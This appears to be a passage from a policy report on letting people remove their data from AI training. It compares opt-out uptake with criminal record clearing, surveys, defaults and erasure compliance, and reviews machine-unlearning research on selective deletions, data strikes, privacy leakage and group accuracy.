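People with a conviction usually know that they have one, and clearing it has no obvious downside for them. The 6.5% uptake in Michigan is therefore a fairly good measure of how much ignorance and paperwork reduce uptake. By contrast, Jana may not know that an AI company has her forum post, and many of the other members may not mind. Low uptake in AI would therefore be weaker evidence of an injustice than low uptake in Michigan. Meta's objection form is also much easier to complete than a Michigan petition, which has 11 instructions and requires trips to the police station. There is no good reason to expect the same percentage for AI.

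The Detroit finding probably applies better to AI data removal. A free service with professional staff still lost nearly half of its eligible clients along the way. Most people who object to AI training have no such service, so a simpler form alone is unlikely to bring in everyone who would want their data removed.

A state has a finite list of records, each with a name, a date of birth and a case number, but misspelled and missing entries still seem to have left about a third of the eligible charges visible in two states. Meta's data about its own users is similar to such a list, because every post has a date and belongs to an account, often with a stated age. A rule such as "remove all posts older than ten years" would be no harder to run than a Clean Slate law. Jana's forum post, by contrast, has no name on it, and the results from Michigan and Pennsylvania are almost no guide to how many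 such posts a company would find.

The legal rules also differ. Clean Slate laws work because legislators specified which offences qualify and after how many years. The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR depends on weighing a person's situation against the company's interests, and a computer can't do that, just as it can't decide what is "consistent with the public welfare". American states automated the cases that a fixed rule could describe and kept petitions for the rest. Data protection law could do the same, with automatic removal for children's posts or accounts unused for years, and requests for everything that needs a closer look.

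The Detroit figures suggest that judges' weighing of each case may matter less than lawyers think. Of the clients who filed a petition, 98% had at least one conviction cleared, a few of them only through the automatic system. The office had screened out hopeless cases beforehand, but judges rarely refused the petitions that remained. If regulators found that companies' balancing under Article 21 nearly always favoured the person for a certain kind of data, they would have a good argument for replacing it with a fixed rule.

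An AI company has a financial reason to keep its training data, whereas the bodies that clear records in Michigan and Delaware have no financial reason to keep those records public. Connecticut and Delaware fell years behind even though the law, the governor and several agencies all nominally supported clearing records, so a regulator should expect a company to be at least as slow. The company would also be reporting on its own work, which makes the outside audits that Chien recommends for states even more important.

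In both fields, copies survive the removal. Of the Detroit respondents who reported an expungement, 10% said the conviction had later turned up in a background check, and 47% didn't know whether it had. Another study that Chien cites compared the official records of 101 people with private background checks, and found that 60% had at least one false entry on a check from a regulated company. American law requires these companies to aim for accuracy, and a company can correct its file by downloading the state's data again. A trained model can't be corrected this way, because deleting Jana's post from the training set doesn't change the model.

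In one respect, automatic removal suits AI better than it suits criminal records. A nurse has to know that her conviction was cleared before she can confidently apply for a job. If a company removed Jana's post from its training set, the next model couldn't learn about her panic attacks from that copy, so she would benefit even if nobody told her.

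## How many people ask for removal, and who they are

Most people who could object to AI training never do, and whether removal should be on request or automatic depends largely on why. They may not mind, in which case removal on request works as its defenders say. They may never have heard of the training, in which case only better notices or an automatic rule would help them. Or they may know about it and mind but find it too much trouble to ask, which a single request that reaches many companies could fix. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what people want, what they have heard and how hard it is to ask, as well as how many requests they make.

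### What Meta's users said they wanted

In June 2025, a few weeks after Meta began training AI on European posts, noyb had the Gallup Institute survey 1,000 people in Germany who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. Of these, 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI, 66% didn't, and 27% didn't care. Men were more willing than women, at 10% against 4% (noyb, *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025).

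About 73% had heard of Meta's plans, but far fewer remembered hearing about them from Meta. Of the Instagram users, 40% recalled the in-app notification, and 39% of the Facebook users recalled the email. Among people over 60, 48% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many unwilling users failed to object because they didn't know about the plans or the objection form. If people who had heard of the plans were as likely to mind as people who hadn't, 18% of all users minded and had never heard of them (0.66 × 0.27), while another 48% minded and had heard. So about a quarter of the unwilling users couldn't have objected because they didn't know about the plans. The true share is probably higher, since someone who saw a headline about Meta and AI may not know that a form exists. If only the 40% who remembered a notice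 knew about the form, lack of knowledge would explain up to 60% of the cases in which unwilling users didn't object.

noyb is a party to this dispute, and the result supports its argument that users didn't expect the training. It also stretched the numbers a little when it applied them to the whole EU. It says that 27% of 274 million users comes to 68.5 million people who never heard of the change, but 27% would be 74 million, and Germans may not be typical of Europeans anyway. The sample itself looks sound. The bigger problem is that it costs nothing to say no in a survey, so the 66% includes people who would never spend two minutes on a form.

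In a DuckDuckGo survey about chatbots, 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that AI companies may train on their conversations, CyberInsider reported. After learning how companies may handle the data, 58% were uncomfortable with the training and 30% were very uncomfortable. DuckDuckGo sells itself as the private alternative to Google, so it has an interest in the results. According to its *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, which makes the discomfort easy to believe.

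The 30% could change the result of the invented example, where only 100 of the 1,000 people minded a lot and removal on request did better if at least 22 of them completed the form. If 300 people valued removal at €50, automatic removal would bring a total gain of €10,700, and each completed request would still bring €42. Removal on request would then do better only if at least 255 of the 300 (85%) completed the form, and no system that relies on requests comes close to that. Being "very uncomfortable" doesn't have to mean valuing removal at €50, and people may care less about old public posts than about their chats. But the screening argument works only if the group that minds a lot is small, and there isn't much evidence that it is.

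### The missing count of objections

By June 2024, Meta had sent European users 2 billion notifications and emails that explained its plans and linked to the objection form, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. That is about seven per user, based on noyb's count of 274 million users. Meta doesn't seem to have published how many people used the form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published how many users switch off training in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini either.

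Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate the uptake gap. The public information is consistent with either 2% or 40% of Meta's users having objected. If 2% did, about the same as the share of adult Californians who have used DROP, then only one in 33 of the users who said they minded objected, and the form is close to useless for finding out who minds. If 40% did, then about six in ten of the users who said they minded objected, which would be an excellent result for removal on request and would seriously weaken the case against it.

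Meta must know how many people have objected, because it can't honour an objection without recording it. Regulators could also ask for the figure. Ireland's Data Protection Commission told Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked, and the number of people who use them is an obvious thing to include. The figure would be useful to courts as well. The Cologne court counted the objection form in Meta's favour four days before the training began, when nobody could have known how many people would use it.

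Academic studies of chatbot settings are too small to fill the gap. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four of the students interviewed had opted out of training and five had kept the default. One student who opted out doubted that it would do anything. Two who kept the default said they didn't want to lose the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. In ChatGPT, memory and training are separate settings, so they may have accepted training to keep a feature it didn't affect.

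### Switching off training in late 2026

Most big consumer AI services train on users' data unless they opt out. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a small site that compares companies' policy pages, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as training by default when it last checked them on 2 December 2026. The 15 include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Mistral and Perplexity. The site lists Microsoft Copilot as not training by default, although *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined, including Microsoft, trained on what users typed.

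Social media is similar. In May 2026, Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted the clicks, switches and pieces of information needed to opt out on each of the ten most popular platforms. Eight trained on users' content by default (PPC Land, 2026). Discord said it didn't train on user data, and Surfshark couldn't determine whether the video app Kwai did.

| Service | Trains by default | How to stop it |
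|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Yes | Settings, then Data controls, then turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Yes | Settings, then Privacy, then turn off "Help Improve our AI models" |
| Gemini | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep activity", which also stops Gemini saving chats |
| Facebook and Instagram, EU and UK | Yes | Objection form in the privacy centre, 8 actions |
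| Facebook and Instagram, US | Yes | No way to object |
| LinkedIn, X, Snapchat, Pinterest | Yes | A switch in the settings, 3 to 5 actions |
| TikTok | Yes | Request form, 19 actions |
| Reddit | Yes | No way to object |

Some of these requests take less than a minute once a person knows where to look. TikTok is at the other extreme, requiring the user to choose a country, confirm a username, pick a legal basis for the objection and write a justification before it accepts the request. Very few people can say which legal basis for data processing they object to, and those who can are probably trained in law.

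The opt-out settings also don't cover all data. Voice mode in ChatGPT has its own training setting, and so do the working environments of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The opt-out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user opts out, Anthropic also stops using stored chats in future training runs. However, it keeps the data in training that has already started and may use conversations that its safety software flags, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

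Gemini's "Keep activity" setting is easy to turn off, but new chats then no longer appear in the user's history, and Gemini can't connect to Gmail or Google Docs or carry out longer tasks. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also says that chats human reviewers have already seen are kept for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A person can object to training and still leave the setting on to keep their chat history. ChatGPT would be a useful comparison because turning off training there doesn't affect the history. If far more people opted out of training on ChatGPT than on Gemini, the difference would be a rough measure of how many Google users accept training only to keep features they need.

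Anthropic has come closest to asking all its users whether it may train on their chats. Until 2025 it trained on Claude chats only if users had explicitly allowed it, but in August that year it switched to using them unless the user turns the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Existing users had to make a selection by 8 October to keep using Claude, and new users choose when they sign up, so almost every active user has made some kind of decision, if only by clicking through a window. Anthropic's figures would probably be the best evidence anywhere of what people choose when they have to answer.

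### Requests that go wrong

Some people try to opt out and fail without noticing. In November 2025, a post on X with 1.6 million views told Americans to submit a form to stop Meta's training. Briceño (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found that the form only lets people report answers in which Meta's AI reveals someone's personal information. Meta's American users had no way to opt out, and still don't seem to. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, the journalist Cole (2026) tried to reach the European form from an American account by pretending to be in London. The option appeared, but the form would not open. Two European users Cole cites got an email approving their objections.

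Others don't understand what they are choosing. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) showed people different privacy controls and asked how willing they would be to use a chatbot that had them. The odds of being willing were about a third as high among people shown a training opt-out as among people shown a button for deleting their data. Some said they couldn't decide because they didn't know enough about how AI models are trained, or weren't sure whether their data would train only their own chatbot or everybody's. Some also felt betrayed, presumably because they first learned about the training from the offer to stop it. A company that advertises its opt-out may therefore lose customers, which is a good reason to expect opt-outs to be hard to find.

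Among the social media posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one user had just discovered that an AI company had been training on their posts for two years. Another kept finding that their privacy settings reverted after every major update. Complaints like these don't show how often such problems occur, but a setting that reverts undoes a person's request, and they may never find out.

### Who uses older privacy rights

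*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), by Theo Bertram, Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google, reports that about half a million people and organisations had asked the search engine to remove 3.2 million web addresses from results for their names. One thousand of them accounted for 16% of the addresses, an average of about 500 each, compared with five or six for everyone else. These heavy users included law firms and reputation management companies.

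The yearly figures Solove cites add up to nearly the same total as the addresses, so they probably count addresses, not people. If so, about one person in 1,000 across the EU used the right in five years, rather than one in 900 every year.

General surveys give much higher figures. In a 2019 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, 57% had heard of the right to have their data deleted and about 13% said they had used it. Respondents may well have counted closing an account or unsubscribing from a newsletter. In Cisco's 2023 survey of 2,600 adults in 12 countries, 42% of those aged 18 to 24 said they had asked a company for the data it held on them, compared with 6% of those aged 75 or over. Cisco sells security products and the answers are self-reported, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference between age groups.

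The age gap in Cisco's survey runs the opposite way to the one in noyb's. In noyb's, people over 60 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to remember Meta's notices, but if Cisco's figures are right, older people are much less likely to use a privacy right. The surveys covered different questions in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive. Older people may be more likely to give up at the request form, and younger people to miss or forget the notice, in which case fixing only one would help one age group more than the other.

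Organisations receive very few erasure requests. When 32 European regulators questioned 764 public bodies and companies, most had received none in two years, and about 70% got fewer than ten a year, the EDPB reported. The regulators had picked many of them because they handled sensitive data or large amounts of data. Customers asked more often than employees, job applicants or people dealing with public services. This is probably because customers can go elsewhere, while someone waiting for a job or a benefit doesn't want to annoy the office that decides.

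Seven of the regulators noted that vulnerable people, such as the elderly or asylum seekers, and the parents and guardians who act for them were overrepresented among those asking for erasure. So the people with most to lose do sometimes ask, contrary to what critics of removal on request would expect. But they may well have had help from a guardian or support worker who knew the procedure, and nobody gives that help to people who want their posts removed from an AI model.

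### Opting out of sharing health records

England lets patients refuse to have their confidential health records used for research and planning, and about one patient in 20 has done so. More than a million people opted out in June 2021, when campaigners and newspapers attacked a government plan to start collecting records from family doctors. The government postponed the collection. Many of those people must have been willing to object earlier had they known, since patients hadn't suddenly started to care more about privacy that month.

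Patients who opt out may still have their records used to train AI. Researchers in London trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England to see whether it could predict illnesses and hospital visits. New Scientist reported in May 2025 that the national opt-out didn't apply because the health service had first removed names and other identifying details. England's family doctors objected that nobody had consulted them, and the health service paused the project the next month.

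There is a reasonable case for the rule, since every patient left out makes the data a little worse for research, and the model stayed inside a secure system. But someone who has told the health service not to share their records for research would surely think this covers an AI model. The rule also relies heavily on a promise to remove identifying details from a dataset that includes nearly every illness a person has had.

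### What defaults do

Australia has tried both opt-in and opt-out enrolment for its online health record, now called My Health Record. Australians could sign up from 2012, and after six years about six million had a record, roughly 24% of the population. The government then decided to create one for everyone who didn't object by the end of January 2019. About 2.5 million people objected, and 90% of Australians ended up with a record.

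When Australians had to sign up for the record, 24% joined, and 10% left when they had to opt out. The other two-thirds or so would have kept whichever default the government chose. The comparison isn't perfect, because the opt-out period brought a lot of publicity and doctors had signed up many of the early users. Still, a government would have concluded from the 10% alone that Australians wanted the record, or from the 24% alone that they didn't.

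Experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% agreed. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. A 2019 review by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 such experiments and found a large average effect that varied a great deal between studies.

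The group without a default shows which default comes closer to what people choose when they have to answer. For organ donation, that was opt-out. In noyb's survey, 7% said yes to a similar question about AI training. By that test, the default for Meta's training should be opt-in, and automatic removal would match people's answers better than the present system does. This conclusion depends heavily on a survey that noyb paid for, and Anthropic's figures, if released, could confirm or undermine it.

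There is now evidence from websites about defaults for AI training specifically. Website owners can ask AI companies not to copy their site for training by adding a line to a small file called robots.txt. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and worked out whether the owner or the company that provides the site had written the line.

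Between 0.7% and 3.8% of the sites in each country opted out. When a provider opts its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of their sites are opted out. At most 2.1% are when owners have to turn the setting on themselves, and the rate is only 0.19% on the website builder Squarespace. Most Czech opt-outs come from the online shop platform Shoptet, which added the opt-out line in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

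Lawenda points out that owners of small shops may be happy to have AI companies read their product pages, since they want chatbots to recommend them. That would explain why so few opt out when they have to do it themselves, but not why only about 1% of Shoptet's shops have opted back in with a line that permits all uses. Owners probably haven't thought much about it either way. If so, neither figure is good evidence of what they want, and the company that chose the default has in effect decided for them.

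Sites on a list of the most popular ones were 3.6 to 13 times more likely to opt out than the rest, and among German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out. Big sites have lawyers, technical staff and content that AI companies would pay for. People who already have advice and something valuable to protect are probably also more likely to ask for removal, though nobody has measured this for AI training.

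This affects people who have never owned a website. An old health forum like Jana's may run on software that somebody else provides. If the provider adds the line by default, scrapers that respect it will skip her post without her or the forum's operator having to do anything.

### What happens after a request

The number of removal requests overstates how many people get their data removed, because companies ignore some requests. For *Consumer Beware!* (2025), Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked all 543 data brokers then registered in California for the personal data they held. More than 40% never answered, although the law requires them to. Many of those that replied wanted proof of identity, and some asked for details they didn't already have, so making a request could mean giving a broker more personal data.

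These were requests to see data, and brokers may treat deletion requests differently, particularly those that come through DROP.

European organisations seem to do better. Almost two-thirds of the regulators rated compliance among the 764 organisations as average, and a few rated it as high. Regulators that opened formal investigations found that most refusals were justified. Organisations tended to refuse either very few requests or more than half. The EDPB thinks those that refused more than half can usually rely on a legal exception, such as a duty to keep records.

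The rating is probably a bit generous. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations and fewer than one in ten took part, some of the others perhaps because they feared an investigation. Even among those that answered, the regulators found several ways in which a person could get a confirmation and keep less privacy than they thought:

- Some organisations closed the person's account but kept the data in their internal systems.
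- One assumed that the right to erasure never covers personal data in emails.
- Many left backup copies out without giving a reason.
- Some altered the data so that it was supposed to be anonymous, but the method was too weak.

Seventeen of the regulators found organisations with no proper procedure for handling requests. This was most common in small organisations that rarely received any, so the few people who did ask got a worse service. AI companies receive far more requests than a town hall does and can't blame a lack of requests, but the problem with account closure and backups could easily recur. For example, a developer may delete a chat from the user's history and still have a copy in a training set it has already prepared.

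### Fairness between those who ask and those who don't

Keeping the data of everyone who doesn't ask for removal would be fair if they were all indifferent, but the surveys make that hard to believe. On noyb's figures, roughly one Meta user in six minded their data being used for AI training and had never heard of Meta's plans. Their data is in the training set on the same terms as that of the 7% who wanted it there. Hundreds of thousands of English patients responded once newspapers told them what was going on. Removing data only on request treats people with the same wishes differently, for no good reason, depending on whether they happened to read about it.

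At least for the big chatbots, the difficulty of opting out is a weaker complaint than people not knowing they can. Opting out of ChatGPT takes three or four clicks, which is reasonable, and people who know about the setting but don't bother to use it perhaps don't object. It is much harder to defend TikTok's process, which takes 19 steps and a legal argument, or a Gemini setting that also takes away the user's chat history.

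Where people live matters more than how much they mind or how good the notices and forms are. Germans can object to Meta using their data to train AI, but Americans can't, however much they mind. Reddit users can't object either, wherever they live. Better notices or forms wouldn't help them, because they have no form to fill in.

The difference between private users and business customers is the hardest to defend. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business, enterprise and education plans by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial customers. Businesses have lawyers who read contracts, and they wouldn't buy the product otherwise. If Jana's hospital bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI would by default keep her questions about the ward's holiday rota out of training, even if she didn't know the setting existed. If she asked the same chatbot about her panic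 attacks from her own account at home, OpenAI could train on those conversations until she found the setting and turned it off.

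## What selective requests do to a model and to people who did not ask

Researchers testing a method for removing data from a model usually delete examples picked at random, but real requests aren't random. Jana would ask a company to remove her post about panic attacks, and other members who regret what they wrote about their health might do the same, while people who posted recipes wouldn't bother. A model that has lost 5% of its health posts may behave differently from one that has lost 5% of all posts, and any change also affects people who never asked for a removal.

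### Requesters who watch and requesters who coordinate

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) examines how much it matters who requests deletion. It distinguishes requesters by what they know when they ask.

An adaptive requester decides whether to request deletion after seeing how earlier deletions changed the model. For example, Alice tries a new chatbot whose developer updates it after every request, and finds nothing about herself. After weeks of other people's deletions, it starts repeating her personal information, so she requests deletion too. A non-adaptive requester has to decide at the start. Bob tests a model that a company plans to release for download, finds nothing about himself and doesn't request deletion. The company then processes all the requests together and publishes the model, which now repeats Bob's information, and he can't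 do anything about the published copies.

Individual requesters know only their own data and what the model reveals, as with patients in a medical study who have never met. But collective requesters, such as a guild of romance authors that votes for all its members to request deletion, know what is in the whole training set.

To compare these types, Cianfarani and Cohen assume that requesters want to do as much damage as possible with a fixed number of deletions. They start with an invented learning problem in which the population contains several kinds of example, each with a correct yes-or-no answer. The model memorises the answer for every kind in its training set and guesses for the rest. It therefore starts guessing about a kind it has memorised only when the last training example of that kind is deleted.

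Suppose two types are equally common, the training set has about 500 examples of each, and the requesters can delete 500. Each type has a roughly even chance of having more than 500 examples, in which case the requesters can't delete all of them.

- Collective requesters know both counts, so they fail only if both types are too big. They succeed with probability 3/4.
- Individual requesters have to guess which type is small enough, and succeed with probability 1/2.
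- Success makes the model guess for half the population, so it gets 25% of all answers wrong. The expected error is 18.75% with coordination and 12.5% without, a ratio of 1.5.

Watching the model matters less in this setting. The best adaptive individuals, who watch the model, can do at least 1.064 times as much damage as the best non-adaptive ones. Collective requesters gain nothing from watching if the developer retrains from scratch, because the final model depends only on which examples are missing, and a group that knows the training set can work out the best list of deletions in advance.

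### Deleting 9,000 images

Cianfarani and Cohen also trained image classifiers on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They deleted 9,000 (36%) in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch. Some simulated requesters chose photographs by Shapley value, the average amount an example adds to a model's accuracy across all the smaller training sets it could join.

| How the requesters chose photographs | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
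|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again as deletion went on | 62.7% |

The model lost more than four percentage points from random deletion, and deleting by a single ranking made this only slightly worse. Repeatedly ranking the remaining photographs caused the large loss. Requesters with more ordinary motives did about as much damage as random ones. Some wanted the model to stop giving correct answers about them, and others feared that an attacker could detect their data.

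These figures are best read as upper limits on the harm that ordinary people's requests do to a model. Jana doesn't want to make Meta's chatbot worse, and she couldn't calculate the value of her post even if she did. But the figures aren't proven limits on what a determined group could do, because the rankings are rules of thumb. The group that reached 62.7% could have submitted its final list on the first day, and retraining would have produced the same result, so 81.6% is far from the worst that a one-off list can do.

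The experiments used one small dataset and one type of model, and the developer did not try to repair the damage, for example by collecting new photographs. The outcome also depended on how the developer removed the data. Accuracy hardly fell with SCRUB, a method that adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it.

### Data strikes

Some people might want to do this damage. In a data strike, users withhold their data from a company to put pressure on it. Earlier researchers have simulated strikes against systems that recommend products or films. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that deletion requests could serve the same purpose, and that a group could also use them to remove harmful behaviour from a model.

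Their invented learning problem suggests that a striking group has little power while other examples of the same thing remain, and a lot once it can remove the last one. Removing every example is hard on the web because people copy things. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, filtered a large collection of web text to leave out every site that blocked AI crawlers. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a 50-word passage with the New York Times website, which was among the sites removed. Afterwards 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

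A data strike would work better on a small rare-disease forum whose posts nobody has copied. But the people most harmed would be other patients who ask a chatbot about the disease, and the strike might have little effect on the company.

### When one person's deletion exposes another

Deletion can also reveal information about people whose data remains. Cohen and colleagues used the example of a sum to show that deleting a number can reveal it. They think a person may reasonably accept that risk for herself, but they are mainly concerned about the people who didn't make that choice.

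Suppose a clinic publishes the median salary of five nurses, who earn €31,000, €34,000, €38,000, €41,000 and €45,000. The median is €38,000. The nurse who earns €45,000 asks the clinic to remove her data, and it recalculates. With four salaries left, the clinic takes the lower of the two middle ones and publishes €34,000. Anyone who saw both figures now knows the exact salary of another nurse, who made no request.

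One could object that a median always reveals somebody's salary. The paper therefore constructs a task that a program can perform once with strong protection for everyone, using differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single person's record has much effect on the result. Deletions then break the protection:

1. The dataset contains real records and a few dummy records that belong to an attacker.
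2. The program gives approximate answers to one batch of counting questions about the real records. The number of dummy records determines which batch.
3. One batch gives away very little. The attacker then requests the deletion of some dummies, and the program has to answer the next batch.
4. Once all the batches have come out, the attacker combines the answers and reconstructs almost every real record.

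The attacker needs only a few dummy records, and the number needed can grow far more slowly than the dataset. The program does exactly what perfect retraining requires, because each answer is the one it would have given if the deleted records had never existed.

A more realistic program has a similar weakness. It sorts numbers into a low and a high cluster and reports each cluster's average. If an attacker deletes one of their own high numbers, the high average falls, and a borderline number may switch clusters. The attacker can then calculate that number from the changes in the averages. This happened several times in the paper's simulations.

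These attacks require someone to see the results before and after each deletion. A developer can make this harder by applying requests together in its next model, though people in Bob's position then find out too late that the new model exposes them. Automatic removal has an advantage here because, if a rule deletes all posts older than ten years on the same day, an attacker can't choose which records disappear or in what order.

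### A definition for the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose that a deletion method should be "undeleted-safe". In the simplest version, where the attacker fixes the deletions in advance, this means that

Sim( A(D), y₁, …, yₖ ) ≈ ( A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ) )

- D is the dataset and A(D) is the first published result.
- y₁ to yₖ are the deleted records, and A(D, y₁) is the result after the first deletion.
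- Sim is a simulator, a program that sees only the first result and the deleted records.
- ≈ means that the two sides are nearly impossible to tell apart.

If the simulator can imitate the whole series of results without seeing the remaining records, the series can't reveal anything more about them. Stricter versions cover attackers who decide what to delete as they go.

The remedy is to publish one result with noise and then subtract only what people delete. The five salaries add up to €189,000. The clinic might publish €191,000, and when the nurse on €45,000 leaves, it publishes €146,000 instead of calculating a fresh total. Anyone who knew the first figure and her salary could have worked this out, so the new figure reveals nothing more about her colleagues. For a median, the clinic could publish noisy counts of how many nurses earn between any two amounts, and subtract from those when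 a nurse leaves. The noise needs to grow with the number of deletions only if the clinic also wants to protect the nurses who leave.

The definition does not limit what the first result reveals, and a company that ignores every deletion request fully satisfies it, because the company never publishes anything new. The definition can therefore only supplement a duty to erase. The remedy also suits results that a program can compute from sums and counts, and a large language model cannot be computed that way.

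### The onion effect

An older experiment shows that removing the most exposed data can expose other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given photograph had been in the training set. When tuned to mistake only one in 10,000 photographs from outside the training set for a training photograph, the attack recognised 1.5% of the training photographs.

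They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs. The attack had recognised only 0.1% of the other 45,000, so they expected a fifteenfold improvement in privacy. After they retrained the model, the attack recognised 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing 5,000 random photographs instead made almost no difference to the attack.

The likely reason is that an unusual photograph can be safer when the model was also trained on similar ones that are even more unusual. For one photograph, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attacker's success rate from 66% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who checks a model and finds that their data is safe may therefore be exposed after other people have their data removed, as Bob was.

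This problem affects automatic removal as much as requests, because a company that automatically deletes its riskiest records is doing what Carlini and colleagues did. Their classifiers were small, so there is no reason to expect the same figures for a chatbot.

Some evidence from language models suggests that unusual data is harder to protect, even when people ask for its removal. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that standard tests pick the data to remove at random. They planted records containing personal details to stand in for minority data and found at least 20% more leakage from such records after unlearning.

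### Accuracy for small groups

Deletion requests can also reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (December 2025), De Min, Roy and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, then deleted half the photographs of African American people in their twenties and retrained it. The model's accuracy for this group fell from 71.2% to 58.7%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 56.5%, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would hardly have noticed.

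Deleting data can harm accuracy much more for small groups than for large ones. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond men made up 0.8% of the training set. When De Min and colleagues cut this to 0.1%, accuracy for blond men fell by about 20 percentage points. Cutting the share of non-blonde women from 44% to 7% did much less harm because many photographs of them remained.

If half of a group has left, a simple repair is to show the model each remaining photograph from that group twice as often. In the age experiment this brought the group's accuracy back to 69.6%. It worked less well with a small set of bird photographs, where the model saw the few remaining pictures too often and learned their peculiarities. The developer also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and so might have to collect additional sensitive data to make up for the deletions. The GDPR restricts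 the use of data on ethnic origin, as it does with health data.

Correcting for group size can also make each deletion more work. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) deals with hospitals that sort patients into clusters without pooling their records. To count groups equally, the method weights each patient by one divided by the size of their group. If a group has 100 patients and one leaves, the weight of the other 99 rises from 1/100 to 1/99 in every hospital, and summaries at hospitals that received no request may become out of date. The paper proposes that hospitals prepare summaries that don't depend on the overall group sizes, and that a central server adjust the weights.

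*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result that is less relevant to requests. The experiment made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, stop recognising the category "young woman". CLIP then labelled many young women as old, and its accuracy for old women rose by 60 to 71 percentage points in most of the tests, because "old woman" was the only female label left. The experiment blocked a whole category without deleting any training data, which no realistic set of individual requests would do.

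### An example with a million posts

Suppose a training set contains a million posts about health, of which 100,000 are by people with a mental illness, like Jana. The request rates below are invented.

| What happens | Posts left, people with a mental illness | Posts left, everyone else | Share by people with a mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10.0% |
| 2% of both groups ask | 98,000 | 882,000 | 10.0% |
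| 6% of people with a mental illness ask, 2% of others | 94,000 | 882,000 | 9.6% |
| 50% of people with a mental illness ask, 2% of others | 50,000 | 882,000 | 5.4% |
| An automatic rule deletes sensitive posts: 60% and 20% | 40,000 | 720,000 | 5.3% |

If people with a mental illness are three times as likely as others to ask for removal, their share of the posts falls only from 10% to 9.6%. Their share nearly halves if half of them ask, which is the proportion De Min and colleagues deleted. An automatic rule that looks for sensitive posts changes the shares about as much, because it removes far more posts from the group whose posts are more often sensitive.

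### Are petitions unfair twice?

Critics of removal on request can use these results to argue that it is unfair in two ways. People who can't manage the form, or have never heard of it, have their data used against their wishes. If enough people like them do ask, the model also learns less about their group and serves them worse. A woman with panic attacks who never found the form would have her posts in the training set and get poorer advice from the chatbot. She might also be easier to identify, because people with similar posts have had theirs removed.

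The two kinds of unfairness don't always affect the same people, though. De Min and colleagues cite earlier research finding that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request deletion. If so, a model would lose accuracy mainly for the wealthy. Poorer people would make up a larger share of the training set, and their data would still be used against their wishes, but the model would serve them no worse than before, and perhaps better. The argument applies in full only where a small group has many members who ask and others who can't.

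The strongest reply is that so few people request deletion that the effect on a large model may be too small to measure. Only about 2% of Californian adults have used the state's deletion platform. Many records also make little difference on their own. In *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, He, Yang and Chang (2025) tested a simple classifier with 35 training examples. Removing certain examples made it worse and removing certain others made it better, but most of the rest had a negligible effect when removed individually.

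Larger deletions often have little effect on accuracy too. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), deleting a random 20% of the records from three datasets barely changed accuracy. Random deletion is the easy case, but *Challenging Forgets* (2024) also removed the examples hardest for a model to forget. After retraining, the model's accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 94.2% when random examples were removed.

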